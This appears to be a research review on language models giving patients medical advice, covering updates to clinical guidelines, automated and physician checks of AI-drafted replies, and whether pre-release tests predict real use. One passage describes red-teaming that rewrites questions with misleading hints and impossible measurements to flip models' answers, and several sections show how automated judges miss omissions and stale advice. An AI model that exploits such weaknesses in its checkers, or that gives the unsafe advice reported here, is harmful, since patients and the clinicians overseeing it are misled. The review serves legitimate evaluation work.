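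GPT-5 graded each answer on three points. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the current recommendation. Full incorporation, the strictest test, means it also matches details such as who the advice applies to, any thresholds or doses, and how strong the recommendation is. The researchers tested 14 models, and the table shows six of them.

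| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, failed to recognise the change in 2% of cases, but 8.4% of its answers were clinically wrong and 22.1% were incomplete. If all its complete answers were correct, about 14% of its answers were correct but incomplete. Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. Larger models in the same family gave better answers overall, but none narrowed this gap by a statistically significant amount. MedGemma, which has specialised medical training, still had the gap.

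Most of the incomplete answers were not stale, though the researchers studied this in detail only for Qwen3-4B, a small model. It left something out or got part of the revision wrong in 41.5% of its answers, but kept replaced advice in only 5.9% and combined incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. New advice does get lost before it reaches the patient, but outdated advice in the answers explains only a small part of the loss.

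Answers kept old advice most often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7% of answers) or widened the group it applied to (10.6%). The figure was 9.2% when the group was narrowed and 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. The last figure is expected to be low because there is little old advice to keep. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for text length and the years between versions. Changes to procedures also stood out in that analysis.

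Revisions that replaced one recommendation with another had the lowest rate of full incorporation, at 41.1%, though the overall differences between revision types could be due to chance. Length had a clearer effect, with longer new recommendations less likely to be fully incorporated. The GLP-1 revision has both features because it reversed the default recommendation and lengthened it with a list of risk factors.

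Telling Qwen3-4B more firmly to put the updated guideline ahead of the earlier recommendation helped only a little. Answers that kept old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, mixed answers fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the update rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a change that could be due to chance. This makes sense if most incomplete answers come from dropped details, because a model can ignore the old advice and still leave out part of the new advice.

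Two surgeons, one orthopaedic and one cardiac, then graded 300 answers without seeing the software's grades and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 fully incorporated the revision. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 83 were still clinically correct and 61 were wrong, so an incomplete answer is a warning sign but not proof of an error. The sample included 50 extra cases from selected types of revision, so these rates don't apply to the whole dataset.

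### What the errors look like in an answer about semaglutide

The replies below are hypothetical answers to the patient whose semaglutide dose went up three weeks before her knee replacement. Each could come from a model given the hospital's current handout.

| Reply | Fault | Effect on this patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop your injection a week before surgery." | Keeps the old advice | She may stop a drug that her team would have let her continue |
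| "Patients can now keep taking semaglutide before surgery. Skip your injection in the week before." | Mixes old and new | She gets two instructions that conflict and has to choose one |
| "Most patients can now keep taking semaglutide before surgery, so carry on as normal." | Drops a critical qualifier | She continues without telling her team about the dose increase |
| "You may be able to keep taking it, but your weekly injection and recent dose increase raise the risk. Have you felt sick or been constipated? Either way, call your surgical team now." | Leaves out risk factors such as Parkinson's disease | None, if those risk factors don't apply to her |

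The reply that drops the qualifier is probably the most dangerous of the four. It reflects the revision, sounds up to date and gets the main point right for many patients. Under ChronoEvo's definitions, an omission is critical if it materially changes who the advice applies to, under what conditions or how strongly. Here the omission makes advice meant for low-risk patients apply to everyone.

A mixed answer can be hard to tell from a correct one. Suppose a reply says that she can probably continue, but that her team may ask her to pause for a week. It contains the old number but is correct, because the joint guidance keeps that interval for teams that decide on a pause. A grader that looked only for "one week" would mark it wrong. The mixed reply above is wrong because it gives every patient an instruction that only the patient's own team can give.

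The last reply is the best of the four, yet it would fail a strict test of full incorporation. A guideline has to list every risk factor because it covers every patient. A good reply to one person can leave out the factors that her record rules out, which makes it easier to understand. Full incorporation is therefore a good test of whether a model can restate a guideline, but too strict a test of whether it can advise a patient. A fairer standard would require a reply to include every part of the guidance that could change what this patient should do.

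### From guideline tests to patients' questions

None of these tests uses questions in patients' own words. ChronoEvo gives the model a topic and asks for a recommendation, while TempoMed-Bench and the Google study use case descriptions written in clinical language. Patients' questions are less complete, so models would probably do worse on them. But a hospital's handout is much shorter than a professional guideline, so it has fewer branches for a model to confuse.

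ChronoEvo also gives the model the earlier recommendation, which may lead it to keep some of the old text. But the old text also reveals that something has changed, and the model has been told to update it, so a high recognition rate is not very surprising. A hospital whose library contains no outdated guidance would not supply the old advice, although the patient might.

The instructions may also have caused some of the omissions, because the researchers asked for a direct and concise recommendation and then marked answers down for missing details. A model free to write at length might have included more of those details. However, patients need short answers, so a hospital faces the same tradeoff between brevity and completeness.

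These studies used software for most of the work, including the grading. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 found the revisions, verified them and judged the answers. Its verdict on full incorporation matched the surgeons' in 85.3% of cases, but it passed 57.3% of the answers, while the surgeons passed 52.0%. The true figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be a little below 77.9%, especially as a model from the same company graded it. In the Google study, the grader agreed with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those same plans. They call for a separate check of its grades on the revised guidance.

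More fundamentally, ChronoEvo has no comparison with recommendations that stayed the same. If a model also drops a fifth of the important details when it restates guidance that has never changed, the problem is with summarising, not updating. The Google results suggest this, since a model given the full document did almost as well on revised guidance as on guidance in general. The distinction matters because deleting old documents and stressing the new ones would help with updating, but only better handouts, better models or a check for missing points would help with summarising.

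The results favour giving a model approved sources over letting it answer from memory or search the open web, but they do not justify sending every answer unchecked. Even with the right text supplied, the best model in ChronoEvo was clinically wrong in about one in twelve answers. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the error rate may have fallen, but it would have to fall a long way before a hospital could rely on a model for advice about stopping medicines.

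### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with questions from real patients, in their own words. Half would be about recommendations that have recently changed and half about similar ones that have not. Some questions in each half would assume that the wrong advice is correct.

Several current models would answer each question with no source, with the hospital's current document, and with that document plus an older or conflicting one. Each model would answer every question several times, because answers vary from run to run. Before the test, the owner of each document would write down the points each patient needs. Clinicians who did not know which documents the model had been given would then mark which points were missing or wrong, and whether each fault would change what the patient should do.

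A test with 400 questions would measure an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points. If models given the current document answered worse where guidance had changed than where it hadn't, what they learned from older guidance would be interfering, and developers would have to fix that in training. If the models answered equally well in both cases and harmful errors were very rare, a hospital could reasonably rely on its library for most questions. If they answered equally badly in both cases, the problem would be how models condense any document for a patient, and even people who trust approved sources would have to accept that every answer about medicines needs checking.

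## Do software checks and clinicians catch the errors?

If every answer about medicines needs checking, a hospital has to know how many bad answers its checkers will catch. Software and clinicians both miss a large share of the errors, though researchers have mostly tested them separately and on different material.

### Stanford's checker for draft replies

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built an automated judge for the messages that a model drafts for clinicians at Stanford Health Care. To define the possible errors, physicians and researchers listed 37 kinds, and a model proposed 13 more from 1,000 real exchanges. Physicians then reorganised the list into 59 error codes, ranging from a wrong name in the greeting to a missed need for urgent care.

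The judge first checks whether a draft contains any error, then assigns the codes that apply. The plain version receives the patient's message, the draft and some data from the record. The enhanced version also receives up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, matched by physician, department and specialty. A physician then labelled 100 drafts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

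| | Plain judge | Enhanced judge | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts with an error in clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Drafts with an error in communication | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Sensitivity for individual error codes | 0.294 | 0.578 | – |
| Precision for individual error codes | 0.227 | 0.44 | – |

Precision is the share of the judge's codes that the physician also assigned. Of the physician's 102 codes, the plain judge matched 30 and the enhanced judge, which also had past replies, matched 59. Wrong codes fell from 102 with the plain judge to 75 with the enhanced one. Past replies clearly help a judge assign the right error code.

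The enhancements may not help the judge find faulty drafts. The enhanced judge flagged only 36 drafts, so it passed at least 21 of the 57 that the physician considered faulty. The plain judge passed at least 14 of them. A hospital that used the check only to decide which drafts need a second look might do better with the plain version.

The sample also overstates both judges' sensitivity. The researchers chose equal numbers of drafts with and without an error flagged by software, although the enhanced judge flagged only 307 of the full 1,570 drafts. This makes good use of a physician's time, because a random hundred would contain only about 20 flagged drafts. But the errors a judge misses are all in the drafts it passes, which the sample underrepresents. Suppose that all 36 of the enhanced judge's flags were right, so that 21 of the 64 drafts it passed were faulty. At those rates, it would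 catch 307 faulty drafts in the full set and miss about 414, for a sensitivity of 43%, compared with 63% in the sample. This is a rough estimate, since the 64 may not be typical of all the drafts it passed.

Stale replies can cause errors in a judge as well as in a drafting model. Stanford's archive begins in October 2024, the month of the joint guidance on GLP-1 drugs, so the judge could receive five examples of the old advice and flag a correct draft as an error. Matching examples by physician makes this more likely, because doctors repeat the same advice. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports the same limitation in models built on replies stored up to March 2023. Giving the judge the current handout as well would reduce the risk.

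The physician also found many more violations of local procedure, such as which clinic handles which request, than either version of the judge did. Chen and colleagues point out that staff often know such rules without anyone having written them down.

### Judges and missing information

A judge can compare a wrong statement with a source, but when a warning is missing, there is no statement to compare. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell complete answers from incomplete ones, counting an answer as incomplete if it omitted something a patient needed to act safely.

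One study used three models to judge 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, from a dataset called MedExpert, and 1,281 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. Each used a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist written for the question.

The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting a tie as half. The best judge therefore ranked about two in three such pairs correctly, and the worst did no better than chance.

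The other measure is how much reading a judge saves. When the researchers set the passing score high enough for the judge to flag 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 answers and 340 are incomplete, the same share as in MedExpert. Clinicians using the judge would have to read at least 900 answers to catch 306 of the incomplete ones, which is as many as they would expect to catch by reading 900 at random.

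Showing the judges graded examples made them flag more answers, so they caught more of the incomplete ones, but it did not make them better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge marked the answer incomplete for not saying when to stop exercising and seek care. If a service sent the judge's feedback to the model for a rewrite, the new answer would be longer but still lack the clinician's warning. Another model compared the reasons, so these percentages are approximate.

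Stronger models are now available and may do better, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested judges on AI-written clinical notes, also describes a specific weakness in detecting omissions. Its experiments varied what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it got and how the prompt was worded, and also used software to optimise the prompt. None of these changes made the judge good enough to pick out faulty notes.

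When DeLucia and colleagues gave the judges checklists that clinicians had written for each HealthBench question, the judges' AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers excluded this result because another model had used the same checklists to create the reference labels, which inflates the agreement. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklists, the judges scored only 0.50 or 0.51. Even allowing for the inflated agreement, a judge seems much more useful when a person has already decided what the answer must contain, which supports the earlier suggestion of a list from each document's owner.

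### When experts disagree about what is an error

These figures all assume that the labels they were measured against are correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined how reliable such labels are. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split each answer into sections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields, AI researchers and a GPT-5 judge looked for factual errors. Where these reviewers disagreed, medical experts and professional fact-checkers each gave a ruling.

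The table shows how the judge and a single annotator scored against three versions of the truth.

| Reference labels | Checker | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all annotators agreed | GPT-5 judge | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' rulings added | GPT-5 judge | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' rulings added | GPT-5 judge | 90% | 80% |
| With medical experts' rulings added | Single annotator | 87% | 21% |
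| With fact-checkers' rulings added | Single annotator | 75% | 20% |

The judge's output is the same in the first three rows. The annotators had agreed on an error in only six sections, so nearly everything else the judge flagged looked like a false alarm. Experts then examined those flags and upheld most of them. A hospital that validated its judge against the first set of labels would have rejected a useful tool.

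The later figures somewhat overstate the judge's performance. The experts saw sections selected partly using the judge's own flags, and they read its comments before making a final ruling, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them. New runs of the judge, whose flags nobody had reviewed, scored lower on both measures but still found far more errors than a single annotator did.

Adding experts does not produce a firm standard either. Pairs of medical experts ruled on the same 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them. That is close to chance, because the experts called about 89% of these sections wrong, and two people who said "error" that often at random would agree about 80% of the time. Fact-checkers agreed with each other on 67%. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts indicated they needed to do more research first.

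Disagreement among experts limits what any test of a checker can show. Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies, cited earlier, describes a judge whose agreement with experts was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. If physicians agree with each other on 70% of cases, a judge that agrees with them on 70% may be as good as another physician, but the agreement rate can't show which is right when they differ.

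Errors missing from a reference set also make later studies harder to interpret. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts re-examine MedExpert sections that its annotators had passed but the judge had flagged. The experts found errors in 78% of them. Some of the judges' false alarms in the completeness study may therefore have been real faults, although the re-examination covered wrong statements, not omissions. Missed errors also affect any hospital that corrects its flag rate for an imperfect check, because the correction requires reliable estimates of the check's sensitivity and specificity.

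### Few judges have been tested in live use

Hospitals already use automated judges, such as the review agents in Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT, but the published evidence lags well behind. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies up to January 2026. Only one described a judge in production, and four had reached the prototype stage. Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and the rest used a median of three.

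None of the 49 studies tested whether a judge's scores remain stable over time or whether the judge considers the patient's circumstances. A judge needs stable scores to catch stale answers, and it needs to consider the patient's circumstances to catch advice that is correct in general but unsafe for that patient.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn about judges from the same family as the model they grade. Models in a family share much of their training text, so both may have learned that patients should stop semaglutide for a week. The judge would then approve the stale answer, and readers could mistake the high rate of agreement between the two for quality. In 36 of the studies, the judge was a GPT model. They recommend a judge from a different developer, which should help with errors peculiar to one family but will help less with old advice that is common on the web, because every developer's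 training text contains it.

The larger review is more favourable. Among 13 studies that reported how often judges agreed with experts, the median was 83% (range 66% to 96%), with the best results on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. But Li and colleagues note that most of this evidence comes from archived cases, and that a judge may keep applying outdated criteria unless someone updates it. Performance can also drop sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when checking medical concepts (0.78, corrected for chance), but its agreement fell to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts.

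### Physicians reading faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the other kind of checker. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which the physicians could edit before sending. Four drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
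- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, a sensitivity of about one in three. At least 13 of them missed each fault, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one.

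Haste does not fully explain these misses. At least 65% of physicians missed each fault, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft and still left the fault in. Of the drafts here, the vaccination one comes closest to directly testing whether physicians notice a stale answer, and most did not.

The experiment was small, and the patients were fictitious, so physicians couldn't use knowledge from earlier visits, which is a large part of the case for having a clinician approve every message. In another respect the test was easier than real work, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and Biro and colleagues warn that people become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable. Even after the test, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The experiment had no group that wrote replies without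 a draft, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes the physicians would have made on their own.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what she heard, but when she reads a draft reply, she has to work out what it should have contained.

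In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a draft directly and sometimes by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors, so a clinician needs to reread the whole text after each rewrite.

### How a draft changes the reply

An older experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston helps to explain why physicians miss so many errors. In 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six radiation oncologists to answer messages from invented cancer patients, first by writing their own replies and later by editing drafts by GPT-4 (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024).

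The oncologists' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but were less likely to tell patients to come in. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologists judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. Mass General Brigham, which runs the hospital, reported that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

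Chance-corrected agreement between the oncologists rose from 0.10 when they wrote their own replies to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Greater consistency may benefit patients if the draft is right, but it also means a second physician who reads the same draft is no longer an independent check. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current drafts are probably much safer. But the tendency to adopt the draft's assessment comes from the reader, and better drafts may strengthen it. In the Dutch hospital described earlier, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its text, according to Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues.

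*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, compares AI-drafted replies to patients with replies written by clinicians. It measures how much a clinician would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but nearly all of these served as training examples. The tests used three sets with 700 messages in total.

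The best models would have saved about a quarter of the editing. The most worrying gap between models and clinicians was in how often they asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models without special adaptation. For example, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

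A physician who writes a reply from scratch thinks to ask about symptoms. She may not think to ask after reading a fluent paragraph about diet, but the study didn't test this because it compared finished texts and did not observe anyone editing a draft. Special training raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, so developers can fix part of the problem before a draft reaches any checker.

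The Dartmouth results also suggest that a correct reply is hard to define. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as another's draft, it saved only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best model. Clinicians differed most over treatment plans and what to do if things got worse. Some believe that a backup plan burdens the patient more than it helps, so a judge that flags every reply without one would flag their deliberate choices.

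### Do they miss the same errors?

Using both software checks and clinicians will catch most errors if the two miss different ones. The evidence suggests that they miss different errors of some kinds, but that both are weak at catching others.

| Fault | Software judge | Clinician or other reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | Caught 71–80% in Cecil and Freedman's test | Single annotators caught about 20% in the same test |
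| Missing warning or question | Little better than chance without a list of required points | Biro's physicians caught about a quarter to a third |
| Breach of local procedure | Stanford's judge often missed it | Stanford's physician found many more |
| Stale advice | Passes if the judge's evidence or training is also stale | At least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians missed the vaccination advice |

The first row supports using both software checks and clinicians. Cecil and Freedman's judge found errors that every annotator had missed, but it also missed some that annotators had caught. Omissions are the main worry because neither checker is good at finding them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* observes that Biro's physicians missed omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas judges have particular trouble with omissions.

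In Stanford's records, the enhanced judge found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they had discarded. Clinicians evidently rejected many of the drafts with obvious faults, such as another patient's data or a reply that didn't answer the question. Missed needs for urgent care and wrong guidelines were about one percentage point more common in the drafts they used, but those drafts had only 36 errors in total, so the difference is only an error or two. Clinicians may also have corrected some of the errors before sending.

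The overlap matters a great deal for patients. Suppose the software catches 60% of bad drafts and the clinician catches a third.

| How the catches overlap | Bad drafts that at least one checker catches |
|---|---|
| The software catches everything the clinician does | 60% |
| Each checker's catches are independent of the other's | 73% |
| The two overlap as little as possible | 93% |

The middle figure, about 73%, comes from multiplying the two miss rates (0.40 × 0.67), which leaves about 27% of bad drafts uncaught. Even the best case assumes that the clinician acts on every correct flag. In Stanford's sample, more than half of the enhanced judge's error codes were wrong by the physician's standard, so a busy clinician could easily learn to dismiss them. If she accepted only half of the correct flags, the middle figure would fall to 53%. She might also check drafts less carefully when they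 have no flag. If she accepted every correct flag but noticed only one in ten of the errors the software had missed, the pair would catch 64%, compared with 60% for the software alone.

### A trial of both together

A trial would have to measure the overlap directly. Researchers could take real patient questions, remove the names and have a current model draft replies. A panel of clinicians and document owners would plant a fault in one in 20 drafts, such as a wrong dose, a missing warning, an outdated recommendation or a claim that conflicts with the patient's record. Planting faults avoids much of the dispute over labels, because the panel knows what it changed and can drop any fault that not all members consider harmful. Another panel should grade a sample of the other drafts, since natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

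The researchers would assign clinicians at random to four groups:

- **No draft:** they write their own replies.
- **Draft only:** they edit drafts without any flags.
- **Flags at once:** they see the software's flags with the draft.
- **Flags afterwards:** they finish editing, and then see the flags before sending.

The software would check every draft, but clinicians in the draft-only group would not see its flags. For each fault in that group's drafts, the researchers could record whether the clinician, the software, both or neither caught it. The first group would show how often clinicians leave out the same warnings when they write without a draft.

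With 40 clinicians in each group and 200 messages per clinician, the clinicians in each editing group would see a total of 400 planted faults. That would be enough to estimate the share caught to within about five percentage points, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise because some clinicians miss many more faults than others. The researchers should also record the time spent, the false alarms and the good drafts that clinicians made worse.

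A simulation cannot fully reproduce the conditions of working through a full inbox. Li and colleagues suggest first running judges in "silent mode", where they assess real cases but nobody sees or acts on their verdicts, and then holding trials in routine care. A hospital could turn on the flags in randomly chosen clinics. Reviewers who don't know which clinics have the flags could then grade a sample of the messages sent.

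If flags raised the share of faults caught from a third to nine in ten and added little time, hospitals would have good reason to rely on software and clinicians together. If clinicians did better when they saw the flags afterwards, that would suggest they were relying on early flags instead of their own reading. If the software and clinicians missed the same warnings, a second reader of the same kind would add little. The hospital would then need lists of required points for its judge, and might have clinicians answer the riskiest questions without a draft. For an assistant that replies to patients directly, only the software's own catch rate would matter. At the rates measured so far, a person would still need to read its replies to questions about stopping a medicine before they were sent.

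## Do tests before release predict what happens with real patients?

A hospital has to rely on tests when it decides whether to launch an assistant, because no patient has used it yet. The less those tests predict about how the assistant will perform after launch, the more the hospital has to rely on monitoring.

Most of the evidence is about unsafe answers. Hardly any of the studies below checked whether answers were unsupported or stale.

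### Tests without patients

The most direct test is to ask chatbots what patients ask and have doctors grade the replies. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in late 2024, through the websites the public uses. Doctors rated each answer acceptable or problematic and tagged its faults, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They tagged an answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

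The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Several answers recommended giving water to young babies, which can kill them. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient when it mattered. For example, when asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check whether the object might have been a button battery, which a doctor would have to remove urgently.

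The review gives no rate for stale answers because a single tag covers content that is "false, outdated, or problematic". The physicians also did not check whether a source backed each claim, and only one physician graded each answer. The questions came from common web searches, so they are short and include no history. The chatbots are also two years old.

The latest version of *First, do NOHARM* found severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Its cases are more detailed, but they are based on written consultations in which primary care doctors asked Stanford specialists for advice, not on patients' questions. A doctor had already gathered the facts and decided what to ask, which patients find hard to do themselves. Every model did better than giving no advice at all, which would have been a severe error in 37% of the cases.

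Every model did worse when the researchers added or altered details that should not have changed the advice. The researchers also tested some clinical products by hand on about a tenth of the benchmark. Every product they had also tested automatically scored lower by hand, although the two rounds of testing took place at different times.

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tried to make models fail, a method called red-teaming. An attacking program reworked exam questions that a model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds, and read each reply before choosing its next change. It could add a distracting story, plant a misleading hint, insert a physically impossible measurement, change the answer options or reverse the question. About 94% of the correct answers became wrong. For o4-mini, the most robust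 model, the figure was 69%.

That figure does not predict how often patients get wrong answers. An attack that works 43% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 94% of the time, but patients do not keep rewording a question until the model fails. Some attacks also reverse the question, which makes it a different question. But patients do add irrelevant stories and misleading hints. When the researchers limited the attacks to those two changes and impossible measurements, they still succeeded on open-ended health questions about 76% of the time against the six best models.

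A model's score before the attacks did not predict how robust it would be. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the open-ended questions beforehand but was no more robust than the other five models. In a separate test for hallucinations, the most common errors were "false or outdated" facts. That category groups the two together, so this study does not isolate stale answers either.

### When people use the chatbot

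None of these tests includes a patient who has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included both steps, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario and imagined facing it at home. They then listed the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

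When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The table shows at which steps the correct answers were lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
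|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from missing information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and only 7 of those participants added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

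More than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants were barely able to pick out the correct ones, since only 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more for safety. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases when given the full scenario. Participants using the models did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Using the chatbots therefore did not measurably improve or worsen these decisions compared with a web search.

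Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. This is a problem for the many developers, including Baichuan, who train and test medical models on simulated patients.

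The three models that Bean and colleagues tested date from spring 2024, and newer chatbots may recover more of the missing facts through follow-up questions. In the audit by Pu and colleagues, about three quarters of GPT-5.3's answers in ChatGPT included such questions. It is less clear that a better model would help people use its advice. In a randomised study reported in *First, do NOHARM*, 101 physicians wrote plans for patients, in some cases with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. If trained doctors fail to use good advice from a much newer model, patients probably do too.

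The trial shows that an answer can be supported, current and safe as written and still lead to a bad decision, although it did not measure unsupported or stale answers. The patient in the example might write only "do I need to stop my shot?" and remember from the reply only that most people can continue. A test that supplies her full record and grades the text of the reply would miss both problems.

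### What people really asked ChatGPT

The participants in the trial were imagining an illness, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, October 2026) reported on what people had asked for themselves and their families. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, including 15,555 about health from 754 of the users.

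The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ChatGPT's health replies from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and how good the warnings were. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan and varied greatly by topic. More than half of the users with health conversations had at least one that was high-risk.

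| Topic | High-risk conversations, range across the four countries |
|---|---|
| Known conditions, medicines and ongoing care | 39.8–47.7% |
| Symptoms and test results | 33.4–40.3% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7–34.3% |
| General health information | 7.9–11.9% |

A question about pausing semaglutide would belong in the first row.

The judge's figure of one in five is a share of whole conversations, while the physicians' 5% to 13.5% is a share of single answers, so the two can't be compared directly. If 5% of replies were unsafe, independently of one another, 23% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. The two studies could therefore reflect a similar level of risk. To find out whether tests understate the danger, researchers would have to grade test answers and real answers in the same way.

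One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the problem (some conversations had both problems). It suggested diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. In another conversation, it advised against testing a baby for tuberculosis after exposure, contrary to guidelines. The researchers did not record whether any guideline had once supported this unsafe advice, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether it was stale.

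### Counting what the user had said before

The researchers then had the judge rescore 5,657 conversations from 427 users, this time with a profile of the health facts each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. The rescored conversations were riskier than average to begin with, so the increase should not be added to the one-in-five high-risk share for all health conversations.

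Scores for fitness advice changed the most. ChatGPT encouraged one user in India to do heavy strength exercises. The judge scored this advice 6 without the user's profile and 1 with it, because the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. The reassuring reply to the vomiting patient on semaglutide also failed to account for the patient's history. A test that asks one question without any history cannot detect this fault.

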